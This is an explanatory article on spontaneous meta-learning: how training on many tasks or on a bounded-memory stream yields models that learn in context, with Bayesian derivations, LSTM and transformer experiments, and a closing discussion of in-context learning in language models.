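# Spontaneous meta-learning: how gradient descent can produce a model that itself learns, and what follows for safety

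## What does it mean for a trained model to learn?

Spontaneous meta-learning occurs when a machine-learning model develops an ability to learn that nobody set out to train. The usual example is the large language models behind today's chatbots. Developers train them to continue text, but a user who types in a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task will often get a correct answer to the next problem, even though the examples don't change any of the numbers stored in the model. The name comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a report by Ortega, Wang and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind.

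### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants called *weights*. The network multiplies an input by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions, and repeats this over many layers. The intermediate results, called *activations*, vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed until someone changes them.

Training sets the weights. Developers first choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs fall short of what they want. *Gradient descent* then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew a little, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

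$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight, and η sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, currently 1, and multiplies its input by that weight. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6, but the model outputs 2. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is 8 and its slope is −8, so a step with η = 0.1 raises the weight to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 2.88. Training a large model takes a great many such steps, each adjusting many weights at once.

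The loss depends on the task. A language model has a high loss when it gives a low probability to the word (or piece of a word) that comes next. In reinforcement learning, where a model acts in an environment and receives rewards, training adjusts the model to increase its total reward. Whatever the task, the procedure that adjusts the weights is the *outer training process*. Researchers who study mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to meet an objective, call this procedure the base optimizer.

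### Fast change and slow change

Many networks also carry something over from one input to the next. A recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, passes some of its activations forward at every step. Ortega and colleagues write this as

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

The function *f* is the trained network with its weights fixed. It takes the latest observation *x* and the old *memory state* *m*, and returns a prediction (or a choice of action) π and a new memory state. A transformer, the design behind current language models, uses activations for the earlier text instead of passing along a single set of numbers. These activations serve the same purpose as the memory state because they let what the model has read so far affect what it outputs next.

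Experience can therefore change both a network's weights and its activations, but at different speeds. In RL², a reinforcement learning method covered in the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent plays a fixed number of episodes of one task. Its activations change throughout, but the training algorithm updates the weights only at the end of that block. Tiwari, Sareen and Agrawal (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, treating the weights as "slow" and a prompt, which they improve using written feedback, as "fast". They report that changing the prompt takes few resources but usually can't match the results of changing the weights. On reasoning tasks, their method of changing both was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning on the weights alone.

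A change in the memory state is not enough for learning, because every model gives different outputs for different inputs, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Some prompts, however, pose a learning problem, in which the model must find the rule behind a set of examples and apply it to a new case. In Zhao's definition of *in-context learning*, a predictor T with fixed weights θ receives a context of examples C = (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and a query x*, and outputs an answer T(C, x*). Taken literally, this definition includes models that ignore the examples, so it must also require that performance improves with experience. A trained model that meets this requirement while its weights stay fixed is an *inner learner*.

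### One maze or many

Ortega and colleagues illustrate how training can produce either a stored answer or a learner. An agent trained to reach the reward in a single maze ends up with the route through that maze, while an agent trained on a broad class of mazes ends up with a strategy for exploring mazes it has not seen before.

An agent trained on a single maze can store the correct turns in its weights, because they never change. It doesn't need a record of what it has seen during the run. With many mazes, no fixed list of turns earns much reward across the whole collection, so a successful agent has to use what happens during the run, such as which corridors it has tried and where they ended. A good agent wanders at first, but if it is put back at the start of the same maze with its memory state intact, it can go straight to the reward. Its memory state holds the layout of this maze, and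 its weights hold the method for finding the layout. Zhao similarly describes language models as storing a general procedure in their weights and what the current prompt revealed about the task in their activations.

Training of the second sort is *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. The *task distribution* is the range of mazes and how often each one comes up, and it shapes the resulting strategy. If every maze in training had its reward along an outer wall, an agent that never checked the middle would do very well in training but fail on a maze with its reward in the middle. The number of mazes matters too, since with only ten, the weights might just store ten routes.

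The maze example doesn't require a new training algorithm. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) make the strong claim that the difference between ordinary learning and meta-learning is the choice of training data. Ordinary training data contain many examples of one function, while training data for meta-learning contain examples of many functions. The network and gradient descent can stay the same.

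### Early work on learning to learn

The idea predates the networks that made it practical. In a diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. In 1990 Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell argued that a recurrent network can learn without changing its weights, because signals circulating in its loops can store what it has learned. By 1991 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had proposed, in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, writing the rule by which a network's connections change as a formula with adjustable parameters, and tuning those parameters by gradient descent or simulated evolution.

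Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell combined these lines of work in *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001). They presented the paper as introducing gradient descent to meta-learning, though Schmidhuber, in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020), dates his own gradient-based work to 1992. Their experiment is still one of the clearest demonstrations of an inner learner.

The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that can keep information over many steps. Hochreiter and colleagues fed it sequences of examples, each sequence from a different function. At every step the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous input, so it could not simply copy the current answer. The loss counted the error at every step, so the weights with the lowest loss were those that let the network work out each new function quickly. In the hardest test,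 the functions were quadratics in two variables with six random coefficients, and a network with 5,373 weights was trained on 128 of them. Once trained, with its weights fixed, the network could approximate a quadratic of this kind after about 35 examples.

Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no other iterative learning algorithm with comparable performance. That comparison excludes algebra, which can recover six coefficients from six suitable noise-free points. Strikingly, training produced the procedure from random starting weights.

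A simpler test used the sixteen possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs. The network's error jumped each time the function changed and fell again within about ten steps. Younger and colleagues found that the network's memory cells encoded the sixteen functions as a four-digit binary code, and noted that such a scheme works only for small sets of functions. A network trained on a family of functions with three continuous parameters stored three continuous values instead. In both cases, the memory state matched the structure of the task distribution. Of the network types they tried, only the LSTM fully succeeded.

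### Designed, sought or unasked

A learning algorithm can come about in three ways, and they leave developers in quite different positions.

People can design a learning algorithm, as they did with gradient descent and most of the update rules in reinforcement learning. Because the rule is written down, others can read it and sometimes prove things about it.

People can also search for a learning procedure on purpose, which is called deliberate meta-learning. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), searches for good starting weights. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes MAML as an inner loop that adapts the model to one task with a few gradient steps and an outer loop that shifts the starting weights so that the next adaptation goes better. Other researchers train one network to serve as the update rule for another, so the learning still takes place in the second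 network's weights. Only memory-based meta-learning, as in the mazes and the LSTM, puts the whole procedure inside a model whose own weights stay fixed.

The search for update rules has advanced a lot recently. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues) still described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts. In 2025, a successor project, DiscoRL, published a machine-discovered rule, Disco103, in *Nature*. It is named for the 103 human-designed games used in the search. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), Disco103 can match or beat human-designed rules on Atari games and two other sets of game environments. The same paper also examines how such a rule performs with a teammate that is learning at the same time. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) replaced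 the human-designed games with sixteen randomly generated environments, and regards the single run as a proof of concept that cannot show how reliably the method works.

The best way to run the search is less clear. Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared several methods in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025). One method trains a neural network to act as part of the learning algorithm, others copy that network into a second network or a formula, and another asks a language model to propose code. No method was best in every test. When the search was for the function that limits how much an agent's behaviour changes in one update, the language model's proposals did worst in the training environments and best in new ones. Both results are probably explained by the proposals' resemblance to the standard human-designed algorithm that the search started from. When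 the search was for an optimiser that took many more inputs, the proposals and the formulas failed badly, and only the neural networks were usable.

Goldie and colleagues ran each search with a single random seed because of the cost, so some of these differences may be luck. According to their summary, the neural networks handled complicated algorithms best but were almost impossible to interpret.

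The third way is for a learning algorithm to arise without anyone deliberately training for it. People who train a language model on web text don't need to draw up a list of tasks with examples of each, but the set-up still resembles that of Hochreiter and colleagues. The model predicts the next word, and then the actual next word becomes part of its input, just as the LSTM received the previous answer. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), a review of networks with fast-changing memory, argues that next-word prediction already has the form that meta-learning requires and that internet-scale text could supply the variety of tasks. The review makes this point in response to the habit of treating in-context learning as slightly magical. The similarity in form does not show which tasks the text contains or what a model learns from them.

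A team that deliberately searches for a learning rule chooses the training tasks, knows what the rule is for, and can test it in new environments before anyone relies on it. Developers who get an inner learner as a by-product did not choose the tasks with a learning rule in mind, and they may not know there is a learner to test. When Ortega and colleagues named the phenomenon, they warned that it is hard to control what such a model learns to learn. When does an inner learner arise? And what can anyone predict beforehand about the algorithm it will run, the tasks it will work on, and what it will do in situations its training never covered?

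## Why does training on many tasks turn a predictor into a learner?

Ortega and colleagues study the simplest case, a model that forecasts the next item in a sequence. They show that when the training sequences come from many different sources, the forecasts with the lowest possible loss are those of a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities as evidence comes in.

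### Two coins

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and another 20%. Somebody picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly, and a model has to forecast each toss without being told which coin it is.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 such sequences, 500 from each coin. About 400 of the first coin's sequences start with heads, and so do about 100 of the second coin's. The second toss is also heads in about 320 of those 400 and about 20 of those 100. So about 340 of the 500 sequences that start with heads, or 68%, have heads again on the second toss. The best forecast of heads is therefore 50% before the first toss and 68% after one head.

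The 68% figure is an average of the two coins' chances of heads, 80% and 20%, weighted by the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives each coin after one head, 0.8 and 0.2. A model that matches the frequencies in the training data will match Bayes' rule without anyone programming it in, because those frequencies already follow the rule. Ortega and colleagues call the data "Bayes-filtered" for this reason.

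### The general argument

The same reasoning works for any collection of tasks. Let θ be the hidden task, P(θ) the probability of drawing it (the *prior*), and P(x|θ) the probability that task θ produces sequence x. For each training sequence, the developer draws a new θ, generates x from it, and shows the model only x. The product of the probabilities the model gave to each successive item is π(x), the probability it assigned to the whole sequence. The loss is the *log-loss*, −log₂ π(x), measured in bits. An outcome the model gave probability 1/2 adds 1 bit to the loss, and one it gave probability 1/8 adds 3 bits.

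The average loss over tasks and sequences is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,\bigl[-\log_2 \pi(x)\bigr]$$

The bracket does not contain θ, because the model must treat the same sequence in the same way whichever task produced it. The sum over tasks can therefore come first, which leaves

$$-\sum_x P(x) \log_2 \pi(x), \qquad P(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)$$

P(x) is the *mixture* over tasks, meaning how often x turns up in training if one ignores where it came from. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, give a short proof that the mixture is also the best choice of π. The amount by which any other predictor's average loss exceeds the mixture's is

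$$\sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when π equals P.

A mixture may sound like a bland compromise between tasks, but it adapts. To forecast item t, divide the mixture's probability for the sequence up to and including that item by its probability for the items before it, written x₍<t₎. The result is

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t})$$

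The *posterior predictive distribution* is the average of the tasks' forecasts, with each task's forecast weighted by its *posterior* probability, which is the probability of that task given the data so far. A task that made the observed items likely gains weight at the expense of the others. With the two coins after one head, the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

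So the best predictor is a fixed function that always returns the same forecast for the same history, but it still learns in the sense that its forecasts converge on those of the true task with probability one as the sequence goes on. If training contains only one task, the sum has a single term whose weight is always 1, and the predictor learns nothing about the task from the sequence. This was the case for the agent trained on a single maze.

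Calculating the average exactly often takes far too much computation, because it runs over every possible task. Training approximates it by curve fitting. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the average, and each forecast then takes only one pass through the network. This is called *amortised inference*, because the computation is done in advance, during training. One practical example is TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from small tables of data. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes TabPFN as the state of the art on real-world problems of this kind and reports that it does all its learning about a new table in context.

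The argument also holds for losses other than log-loss. *Learning to Infer* (2026) states the general result that the best rule is always the Bayesian one for the given tasks and loss, so the loss determines which Bayesian quantity the network approximates. With squared error, for example, the network approximates the posterior mean. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that a model's avoidable error under this loss is its average squared distance from the Bayesian forecast. Training on rewards is more complicated because the agent's actions affect what it observes.

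### A memory that counts

Now suppose the coin could have any bias between 0 and 1, all equally likely. After h heads and t tails, the posterior predictive probability of heads is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{h+1}(1-\theta)^t \, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^t \, d\theta} = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

or (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). After heads, heads, tails it is 3/5. A model trained on a single coin that lands heads 60% of the time would also forecast 3/5 at this point, but it would have done so before the first toss too. If the next twenty tosses were all tails, it would still forecast 3/5, while the learner's forecast would have dropped to 3/25.

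The formula uses only the two counts, so a predictor can forget the order of the tosses. After ten tosses there are 1,024 possible histories but only eleven possible pairs of counts. Ortega and colleagues draw the predictor as a *state machine*, a set of states with a rule for moving from one to another as each input arrives. Its first few states are these:

| State (heads, tails) | Forecast of heads | Next state after heads | Next state after tails |
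|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 2/3 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1/3 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (2, 0) | 3/4 | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 1/2 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 2) | 1/4 | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| (2, 1) | 3/5 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |

Heads-tails and tails-heads both lead to (1, 1), so on paper the states form a grid.

To see whether training would produce such a machine, Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long. They then plotted its memory state along the two directions in which it varied most. The points formed much the same grid, although the network was never told to count. They made this comparison by eye, and later researchers made it quantitatively.

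The loss depends only on the forecasts, so a network is not penalized for storing heads-tails and tails-heads as different states. Ortega and colleagues warn that a network's memory is often less compact than the ideal machine's, and that training runs with different starting weights can produce different machines. But Genewein and colleagues proved that a model without memory cannot in general match the mixture, however large the model is. How much a predictor has to remember depends on the tasks. For the 80% and 20% coins, it only has to remember the number of heads minus the number of tails. If this difference is s, the 80% coin has posterior probability 4ˢ/(1 + 4ˢ).

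### The price of not knowing the task

How much does the best predictor lose compared with one that knows the task from the start? Call the true task θ*. The mixture P(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is P(θ*)P(x|θ*). The whole sum is at least as large as this one term:

$$P(x) \ge P(\theta^*)\,P(x \mid \theta^*)$$

Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality and gives

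$$-\log_2 P(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 P(x \mid \theta^*) \;-\; \log_2 P(\theta^*)$$

The left side is the best predictor's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that knew the task. The difference is at most −log₂ P(θ*) for any sequence of any length. With eight equally likely coins, this bound is 3 bits, or 0.003 bits per toss over 1,000 tosses.

The bound also shows roughly how rare a task can be in training before the learner has trouble with it. The learner needs at most about 10 bits to identify a task that supplies one in a thousand training sequences, and at most about 20 bits for one that supplies one in a million. If a task never occurs in training, P(θ*) is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

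If every bias is possible, no single bias has a positive probability, so this bound doesn't help. For a uniform prior, a direct calculation shows that the total excess after n tosses is at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 10 bits after 1,000 tosses.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how much a good prior helps a trained network. They trained one small transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time and another on coins of every bias, then tested both on the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 forecasts, the total loss of the transformer with the narrower training was 2.293 bits lower. The difference between the two corresponding exact Bayesian predictors is 2.290 bits, which agrees with the measured difference to well within the measurement error of 0.015 bits.

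### Do trained networks reach the optimum?

The proof describes the best predictor but doesn't show whether gradient descent will find it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using fourteen problems with known exact solutions. Ten were prediction tasks and four were "bandits", in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten LSTM networks per problem. The trained networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian optimum. The ten networks for each problem behaved somewhat differently early in training, then converged.

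Two systems can behave alike but compute their outputs differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. They fed the same observations to the LSTM and to the exact Bayesian agent, and trained a small network to translate the LSTM's memory into the Bayesian agent's state (for a coin, the counts of heads and tails). When placed in the translated state, the Bayesian agent gave very nearly the same output as the LSTM. Translation in the other direction was less successful, since an LSTM placed in a state translated from the counts did not always give the right output. They suspect that the LSTM's memory keeps some information about the order of events, which can't be recovered from the counts.

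One of their checks weakens part of this evidence. On the bandit tasks, the memory of an untrained network was often about as easy to translate as that of a trained one. A recurrent network with random weights probably ends up in a different state for every history, so its state is a complete record from which a translator can compute the counts. Being able to read the counts from a network's memory therefore does not show that the network uses them. The agreement in outputs is better evidence, because an untrained network's outputs are not Bayes-optimal.

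Counting is also an easy algorithm to find. Genewein and colleagues chose a harder problem, in which the coin's bias changes at unannounced moments. The ideal predictor has to weigh all the places where the bias might have changed, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Clever exact methods exist for some versions of the problem. LSTMs and transformers trained on sequences of 256 tosses predicted almost as well as these methods. With the best of ten starting points, only the simplest recurrent network had a slightly larger error, and only on one distribution. It is hard to see how a network could do this well without something that serves the same purpose as the exact algorithm.

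Matching the correct forecast for the next toss doesn't fully establish that a model represents uncertainty about the coin's bias. A forecast of 1/2 is right both for someone certain that the coin is fair and for someone who considers every bias equally likely. After one head, the first person's forecast stays at 1/2, while the second's rises to 2/3. To test for this difference, Aswadi and colleagues had a transformer, trained on coins of every bias, continue a sequence of ones and zeros many times, and recorded the share of ones in each completed sequence. The spread of these shares indicates how plausible each bias is under the model. When the transformer started with no tosses, the spread was close to uniform, like the biases in its training. When it started with 32 tosses, 5 of them ones, the spread closely tracked the exact posterior for the coin's bias.

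Large language models are a looser test, because nobody trained them on a known collection of coins. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more tosses, and attributed their errors mainly to poor starting assumptions, or priors. *BayesBench* (2026) scored models against the (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) rule over 100 flips, with less favorable results. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50% and the larger ones frequently became much too confident. The testers chose the uniform prior behind that rule, and there is no particular reason for a model trained on web text to share it. But the influence of a reasonable prior should fade over 100 flips, so lasting overconfidence would point to a fault in the updating.

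### Learning in a different order

If a trained network approximates Bayesian inference, that resemblance should also hold halfway through learning. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) tested this by comparing ordinary networks, which learned one problem by gradient descent on their weights, with inner learners, which were LSTMs that had already trained on many such problems.

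Ordinary networks learn the parts of a problem in a predictable order. In linear regression, one can split the relationship between inputs and outputs into components of different strengths, and gradient descent picks up the strong ones first. In curve fitting, it finds the slow waves before the fast ones. In the third problem, an agent had to find the rewarding action in each of five situations. Success in one situation spoiled the agent's exploration in the others, so the last took far longer than the first. The delays shrank greatly in the meta-trained LSTMs:

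| Problem | Comparison | Ordinary learner | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | A component 50 times weaker | 9 times as long | 1.05 times as long |
| Curve fitting | The fifth frequency against the first | 6.4 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| Actions in five situations | The last one learned against the first | About 400 times as long | 4.3 times as long |

On linear regression, the LSTMs also needed roughly a thousand times less data. Rabinowitz calculated how Bayesian inference would proceed on the two regression problems, and it also learned all the parts together. An LSTM trained by gradient descent on one fixed regression problem learned it in stages, like an ordinary network, so the architecture did not cause the LSTMs to learn the parts together.

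These experiments suggest that the order in which a learner learns things depends on the prior it starts with. An inner learner can acquire its own order from its task distribution, even though gradient descent produced it, so researchers may not be able to predict its behaviour from what they know about what gradient descent learns first. The outer training process also went through stages. In curve fitting, the LSTM became able to learn slow waves long before it could learn fast ones. In linear regression, the ability to learn weak components came first, which is the reverse of the usual order.

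### What the derivation assumes

The argument requires that some setting of the weights produces the Bayesian forecasts and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues themselves call the second requirement "a very strong assumption". Feder and Urbanke describe a problem on which small transformers fell short. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of hidden values, and the code that matched symbols to pairs changed from sequence to sequence. A predictor that infers the code can learn much faster. After 1,024 symbols, transformers with two layers were still losing 0.134 to 0.143 bits per symbol compared with a predictor given full knowledge of the source. The optimum is 0.038, and a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs loses 0.124. The small transformers had therefore learned to learn, but had missed most of the benefit of the hidden structure. Transformers with eight layers and four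 times as many training sequences reached 0.040.

A network's memory can also run out, or end up in states that it never reached in training. Mikulik and colleagues found that networks trained on 20 steps still worked at 30. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on 256 tosses and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. All of these networks got worse as the sequences grew, although their forecasts stayed reasonable. The exact algorithms don't get worse with length, so what the networks learned matches them only over a limited range.

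The last requirement is that the tasks in use come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Unlike failures of the other requirements, a failure here can affect even a network that has reached the optimum, because Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. When Rabinowitz trained an LSTM only on curves made of the third, fourth and fifth frequencies, it did not fit the other frequencies at all, however clearly they appeared in the data.

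Such failures can be predictable. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64 symbols that stood for pairs of values under a fixed code, then shuffled which symbol stood for which pair for the test. They calculated that an exact Bayesian predictor with the same training assumptions would keep applying the old code and waste 2.237 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer wasted 2.309 bits per symbol, and the exact predictor wasted 2.299 on the same sequences. Such a forecast requires knowing the training distribution well enough to do the Bayesian calculation, which is possible for artificial symbols but not for web text.

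A Bayes-optimal agent also doesn't become more careful in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such an agent acts as if the uncertainty were known, whereas people tend to avoid gambles whose odds they don't know. The paper also changed the training procedure so that agents would respond to their own lack of knowledge, and they did so in simple decision-making experiments.

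## How can this happen when nobody sets up a meta-learning problem?

In the coin experiments, a developer drew a new coin for every sequence. Ortega and colleagues describe how spontaneous meta-learning can happen when nobody divides the data into tasks. A single source produces one endless stream of data, and the model trains on it as it arrives. They argue that a model with limited memory still faces a meta-learning problem, because its forgetting cuts the stream into separate tasks.

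### Cutting one stream into many tasks

The source of the data, called the generator, has a hidden state *z*, and the agent has a memory state *m*. Three functions govern what happens at each step:

$$x_t = h(z_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = f(x_t, m_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = g(z_t)$$

Here *h* turns the hidden state into the observation the agent receives, *g* moves the generator to its next state, and *f*, the part training adjusts, updates the agent's memory. Nothing is random, although a generator can imitate randomness with a pseudo-random rule.

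Suppose that the agent and the generator each have a finite number of states. Over an endless stream, the agent must then return to at least one memory state, *m\**, infinitely often. Whenever it is in *m\**, its memory holds nothing that distinguishes this visit from earlier ones, so it is in the same position as an agent starting a new episode. Ortega and colleagues therefore cut the stream at each visit to *m\**. This is their ten-step example:

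| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ | x₉ | x₁₀ |
| Agent's memory | m₁ | **m\*** | m₃ | **m\*** | m₅ | m₆ | **m\*** | m₈ | m₉ | **m\*** |
| Generator's state | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | z₅ | z₆ | z₇ | z₈ | z₉ | z₁₀ |
| Trajectory | – | τ⁽¹⁾ | τ⁽¹⁾ | τ⁽²⁾ | τ⁽²⁾ | τ⁽²⁾ | τ⁽³⁾ | τ⁽³⁾ | τ⁽³⁾ | … |
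| Task | – | z₂ | z₂ | z₄ | z₄ | z₄ | z₇ | z₇ | z₇ | … |

The agent starts every trajectory with the same memory, but what it will observe depends on the generator's hidden state at the cut. That hidden state plays the same part as the choice of coin did. In the second trajectory, for example, the task is z₄ and the observations are x₄, x₅ and x₆. (One sentence of the original starts this trajectory at x₅, but by the equations the generator produces x₄ when it is in state z₄.)

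If each update to *f* uses a long enough history, it includes many of these trajectories. This amounts to training on a batch of sequences from different tasks, which is the usual way to do meta-learning.

### When is there anything to infer?

The argument also requires *m\** to occur with more than one generator state. The pair (*m*, *z*) determines everything that follows, and there are finitely many pairs, so some pair eventually repeats. From then on, the agent and the generator repeat the same cycle forever. If *m\** occurs with the same generator state every time, all the trajectories are identical, so there is only one task, as in the single maze, and the agent has nothing to work out.

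A small memory rules this out. If the generator cycles through K different states and the agent has fewer than K memory states, at least one memory state must coincide with two or more generator states. This is why it matters that Ortega and colleagues require the agent's capacity to be bounded. Any finite memory guarantees that some state recurs, but the memory must be smaller than the cycle to guarantee that a recurring state is ambiguous.

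For example, a generator with six states can produce a stream that repeats the letters S A A S B B. An agent with six memory states can track its place in the cycle and predict every letter. Another agent has only four memory states, which it uses for "S comes next", "just read S", "read one A" and "read one B". After reading S, it can't tell whether A or B comes next, so its best forecast is 50% for each. Once that letter arrives, it can predict the one after it. It loses 1 bit for every three letters because it has to identify which of two equally likely tasks it is in. This agent is a small inner learner, although nobody divided the stream into tasks.

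The same agent could also use its memory only to count the letters since the last S, without recording which letters they were. It would then lose 2 bits for every three letters, because it would have to guess twice. Its memory states recur too, and each coincides with two generator states, but it learns nothing. So the argument shows only that the training problem has the form of meta-learning. In this example a learner gets a lower loss than a counter, but that doesn't show that gradient descent would find the learner.

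Unlike in the coin experiments, the tasks and their frequencies can change while the agent is learning them. The cuts depend on *f*, which training changes, so after an update, different memory states may recur, at different points in the stream. The Bayesian result describes the best forecasts for a fixed task distribution, so it doesn't carry over directly. The tasks also aren't independent draws. In the letter example they strictly alternate, and the agent would benefit from a memory long enough to use that pattern.

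Exact recurrence is also unrealistic for a neural network. Even twenty 32-bit numbers can take 2⁶⁴⁰ combinations of values, so a network may never return to exactly the same state during training. Ortega and colleagues note that tools from dynamical systems theory can relax the assumption of finitely many states, but don't give the details. For real networks, it's probably best to read the argument as a description of what happens when a model forgets, not a proof that a learner will appear.

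That reading explains why they thought spontaneous meta-learning would be hard to control. The tasks depend on the structure of the data and on what the agent happens to forget, and developers usually have no description of either. This doesn't settle whether the resulting learner would count as a mesa-optimizer.

### Documents as hidden tasks

When a language model is trained on separate passages of text, the breaks between them are built into the training setup. The model starts each passage with an empty context, so it repeatedly returns to the same memory state. The passages differ in language, subject, author and layout, and the model has to infer these from the words so far. Some passages also contain small learning problems. For example, in a list of countries and their capitals, the first few lines show how the two columns are related, and a model that picks this up will have a lower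 loss on the remaining lines.

In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general criterion. They compare the best predictor that sees the whole history with the best one that sees only the current item and its position. If the history lowers the loss, they suggest, training on such data will produce some kind of in-context learning. They think this learning may have roots in ordinary grammar. To understand "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", for example, a reader has to work out from the context what "it" refers to. Even storing one item and repeating it later meets the criterion, and they accept this as a minimal case because a trained network can do it with items that weren't in its training data.

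OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, made the phenomenon famous. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described its training as the outer loop of meta-learning and used "in-context learning" for the inner loop, which runs within a single sequence. They called the distribution of tasks "implicit in the pre-training data". In their tests, the model's weights stayed fixed, and it typically received 10 to 100 worked examples. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The benefit of examples often grew with model size, which they took as a possible sign that larger models are better meta-learners.

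GPT-3's in-context learning did not surprise its developers. An earlier model had shown some of it, and Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to test whether a larger model would do better. The learning still counts as spontaneous because nobody assembled a collection of tasks to produce it. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it met in training. A seven-point gain on trivia questions doesn't settle this, since the examples may have helped mainly by showing what form the answer should take.

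### Which properties of the data matter?

Web text differs from an ordinary training set in many ways, so Chan, Santoro and colleagues built artificial data in which they could vary one property at a time (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images, followed by a ninth whose label a transformer had to predict.

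Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called "bursty", it could instead look up the label among the eight examples, because the character it had to label had already appeared there three times. Another character also appeared three times, so that repeating the most common label wouldn't work.

Chan and colleagues tested which method a network had learned by showing it two new characters, with four examples of each, randomly labelled 0 and 1. Only a network that used the examples could do better than chance. Networks did better on this test when more of the training sequences were bursty and when training included more characters. With 90% of sequences bursty, results improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, a number reached by rotating and flipping the images.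 Burstiness and a large number of rare characters were both necessary. It also helped if a character could have several labels or if its handwriting varied more.

The best possible predictor hardly needs the context in this experiment, because the labels never change. By Lampinen and colleagues' criterion, such data should give little reason to learn in context. But a network in training needs many repetitions to store a label in its weights, and rare characters don't appear often enough for that, so looking up the label in the context is useful in the meantime. Ortega and colleagues' argument also depends on a limit on the learner, but their limit is the size of the memory state, while this one is how quickly the weights absorb facts. Some networks relied less on the context as training continued, which fits this explanation.

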